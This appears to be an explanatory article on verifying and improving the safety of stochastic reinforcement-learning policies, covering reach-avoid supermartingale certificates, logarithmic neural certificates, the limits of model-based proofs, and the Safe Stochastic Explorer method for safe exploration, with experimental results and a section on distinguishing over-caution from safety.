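For p = 0.9, the value V is at least 10 in the failure set. V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, can't borrow and never has favourable odds. Such a gambler has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten dollars, so V reaches 10 in at most a tenth of runs. In the remaining runs the robot reaches the target, because otherwise V would keep dropping by ε on average, and it can't go below zero.

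For "always the ledge" and p = 0.9, the values V(J) = 1, V(N) = 0.75, V(F) = 10 and V(G) = 0 form a certificate with ε = 0.25. V drops from 1 at J to 0.75 at N, and its average one step after N is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. For p = 0.95, V(F) must be at least 20, so the average after N is at least 1. V(N) must then exceed 1 and V(J) must be higher still, which violates the second condition. "Always the ledge" has a certificate for every p below 0.95, but not for p = 0.95.

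Unlike a critic, V doesn't have to be accurate. Any function that meets the conditions proves the bound, however it was found.

### Training and checking a certificate

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks and train them in a loop:

1. PPO trains a first policy, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the failure set.
2. A learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states.
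3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, the verifier passes the states where they fail back to the learner, refines its grid and repeats the process.

The verifier can't visit every point in a continuous space. For the fourth condition, it checks a stricter version at the points of a grid:

average of V at the next step < V − τK

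Here τ is the grid spacing and K limits how much the two sides can change between neighbouring points. If the stricter condition holds at every grid point, the original condition holds everywhere between them. For the second and third conditions, the verifier computes bounds on V over entire cells. If the loop runs out of time, the result is "unknown", which is not evidence that the policy is unsafe.

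Žikelić and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks with a three-hour limit. Their comparison method first proved that the policy reaches the target, then derived what that proof implied about safety. The table shows the highest probability that each method certified.

| Task | Reachability first, safety afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
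| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% |

These figures are lower bounds, so the policies may be much safer, but a guarantee of 90.4% still permits failure in almost one run in ten.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from policies with only a fifth as much PPO training. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three. When the loop could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The method can therefore repair some policies as well as check them, if they are reasonably good to begin with.

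### The limits of scale

Guaranteeing a higher probability p takes more computation because V has to rise from 1 at the start to 1/(1 − p) at the failure set. If the start and the failure set are one metre apart, the average slope between them is at least 9 per metre for p = 0.9 and 999 per metre for p = 0.999. A steeper function needs a finer grid. If the grid spacing shrinks in inverse proportion to the slope, a two-dimensional grid needs about 12,000 times as many cells for p = 0.999 as for p = 0.9.

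In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to output the logarithm of V. The climb is then 2.3 for p = 0.9 and 6.9 for p = 0.999, so by the same reasoning the higher probability requires only nine times as many cells. The fourth condition becomes harder to meet because it now applies to the logarithm of an average exponential, the formula behind entropic risk. Badings and colleagues found that the gentler slope outweighs this difficulty. They also computed tighter limits on the slope of the networks, refined the grid only where it helped, and verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

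The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as it does in grid-based reachability computation. The verifier also needs the equations of motion and the noise distribution, so it can't certify a robot when engineers have only samples of its motion.

### Which conditions to use

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compared five sets of conditions, including those above. Each set is sound, meaning that a function that meets its conditions proves the claim. In general none is complete, so a claim can be true even when no function meets the conditions.

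The reach-avoid supermartingale assumes a region that the system never leaves under any noise. If the noise has a bell-shaped distribution, usually no bounded region qualifies, because an arbitrarily large push always has some probability. One remedy is to require V to be at least 1/(1 − p) outside the region as well. An older approach uses two functions and has the stricter requirement that the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever, which excludes a robot that reaches its goal and later drifts out of the safe area. Two newer sets of conditions avoid both problems and, for a single starting state, can also prove any p strictly below the true probability.

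In a noisy system with two variables, the older approach failed to certify even a probability of 0.15, while one of the newer conditions certified 0.65 in 18 seconds. These results used polynomials for V, which requires the equations of motion to be polynomial too. Neural certificates failed on this example and a second one, but Cao and colleagues limited them to eight units per layer and ten rounds of training. Žikelić and colleagues used 128 units per layer, so the failures are weak evidence against neural certificates in general. A later paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026), addresses completeness for continuous functions, the kind that neural networks represent.

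Ordinary reinforcement learning may also be able to supply certificates. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, a policy's value function contains one. If the robot on the road receives a reward of 1 at every step once it is at G, and the discount factor is 0.9, the value is 10 at G and 6.43 at J. Subtracting each from 10 gives 0 and 3.57. From J, the average at the next step is 0.8 × 3.57 = 2.86, so the quantity falls on average, as a certificate requires. The theorem covers only policies that succeed with probability 1, which excludes the ledge. The experiments used small grid worlds with exactly computed values, and a neural critic's values would still need a verifier.

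### What tests and proofs leave out

Every result so far depends on the model. If the ledge gives way in 1% of simulated runs but 5% of real ones, even a million simulated runs will give an estimate close to 1%. Small errors also add up over many steps. If the model misstates the probability of any set of next states by at most δ, the probability of failure over N steps can be off by up to Nδ, which is 10 percentage points when δ = 0.001 and N = 100.

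A certificate at least lets us calculate how much error it can tolerate. The ledge certificate remains valid for any fall probability below 7.5%, because the average of V after N is then still below 0.75. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses the related problem of what can be reused from a certificate after the system changes.

Neither method can find a mistake in the failure set. If the designer forgot to list blocking a fire exit as a failure, a robot that parks in front of one can still pass every test. Faulty labels cause the same problem. If the engineer uses the same image model for training and testing, and it misses almost half of all failures, the test will miss them too. People therefore have to watch some of the runs and look for harm that nobody listed.

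A single probability can also fail to show how much of the risk comes from missing knowledge. Suppose an engineer thinks a new ledge is equally likely to be solid, with no falls, or loose, with falls on 10% of trips. The risk on the next trip is 5%, as on the original ledge, so both ledges have a value of 0.95. But the chance of 20 trips without a fall is 56% on the new ledge and 36% on the original. An inspection could also show whether the new ledge is solid, whereas no inspection removes the chance of a fall from a ledge that gives way at random.

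Finally, tests of the finished agent don't measure the damage done while training it. On a real ledge, the test would also cause damage, since the agent would fall about 150 times in 3,000 runs.

### Exploring without falling

Safe Stochastic Explorer, the method of Shinde and colleagues, tries to deal jointly with ignorance and harm during learning. The robot knows how random its movements are but not where the hazards are. It starts in an area known to be safe and can measure a danger level in the states it visits. A state is unsafe if its level exceeds a known threshold.

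The robot estimates the danger elsewhere with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each state a mean estimate μ and an uncertainty σ that shrinks as the robot takes measurements nearby. The robot enters a state only if the pessimistic estimate, μ + βσ, is no higher than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, μ is 3 and σ is 0.4. With β = 3, the pessimistic estimate is 4.2, so the robot stays out. The optimistic estimate, μ − βσ, is 1.8, so the state may well be safe, and the robot takes measurements nearby. If these reduce σ to 0.3 and leave μ at 3, the pessimistic estimate falls to 3.9 and the robot can enter.

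Randomness in movement adds two requirements. Every place where the robot might land by accident must also be safe, and it must have a safe way back from each one. The version for continuous spaces drops the second requirement, so the robot can get stuck.

In a grid world where the intended move succeeded only 35% of the time, the robot reached its goal without a violation in all 80 runs. An earlier exploration method that ignored randomness succeeded in 35% of runs and entered a hazard in the other 65%. With only 80 runs, the robot's true violation rate could still be as high as about 4%.

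The continuous version had 425 runs per method. In the relaxed variants, the robot lowers β by 1% whenever it finds nowhere left to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Earlier method, relaxed | 48% | 51% | under 1% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88% | 10% | 2% |

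Violations in 7% to 10% of runs are still too many for an expensive robot. Shinde and colleagues attribute them mainly to poorly tuned Gaussian process settings, and tuning these requires some prior knowledge of the hazards. The method reduces harm during learning, but it depends on a correct threshold, a sensor that measures danger and a reasonable estimate of the noise. Its computation also grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

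### Telling caution from safety

The last column of the table gives the most useful sign of over-caution. A run that neither finishes the task nor violates a constraint counts as safe in the violation rate but as a failure in the success rate, so a report should list successes, violations and unfinished runs separately. An engineer can also record how often a safety filter overrides the agent, and start some runs in states that the agent avoids. If a policy succeeds reliably from those states, the agent's feasible set is too small.

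Another test is to loosen the agent's caution slightly and see what changes. Relaxing β freed about 21 stuck runs in every hundred. Eighteen of them became successes and three became violations, so over-caution had caused most of the lost performance. Relaxing the earlier method produced six more successes and one or two more violations per hundred runs, but half of its runs were already ending in a hazard.

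Shinde and colleagues also had a simulated arm push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping them too far. When they set the method to assume slightly more randomness, violations fell from two in 55 runs to none, but successes fell from 45 to 42 and runs that made no progress rose from eight to 13. The difference of two violations could easily be chance, and 55 runs without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 5%. In a demonstration with two layouts of crisp tubes weighted with rocks and foam, a real arm using the method got past the tubes both times without toppling any. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but two layouts are far too few to estimate a failure rate.
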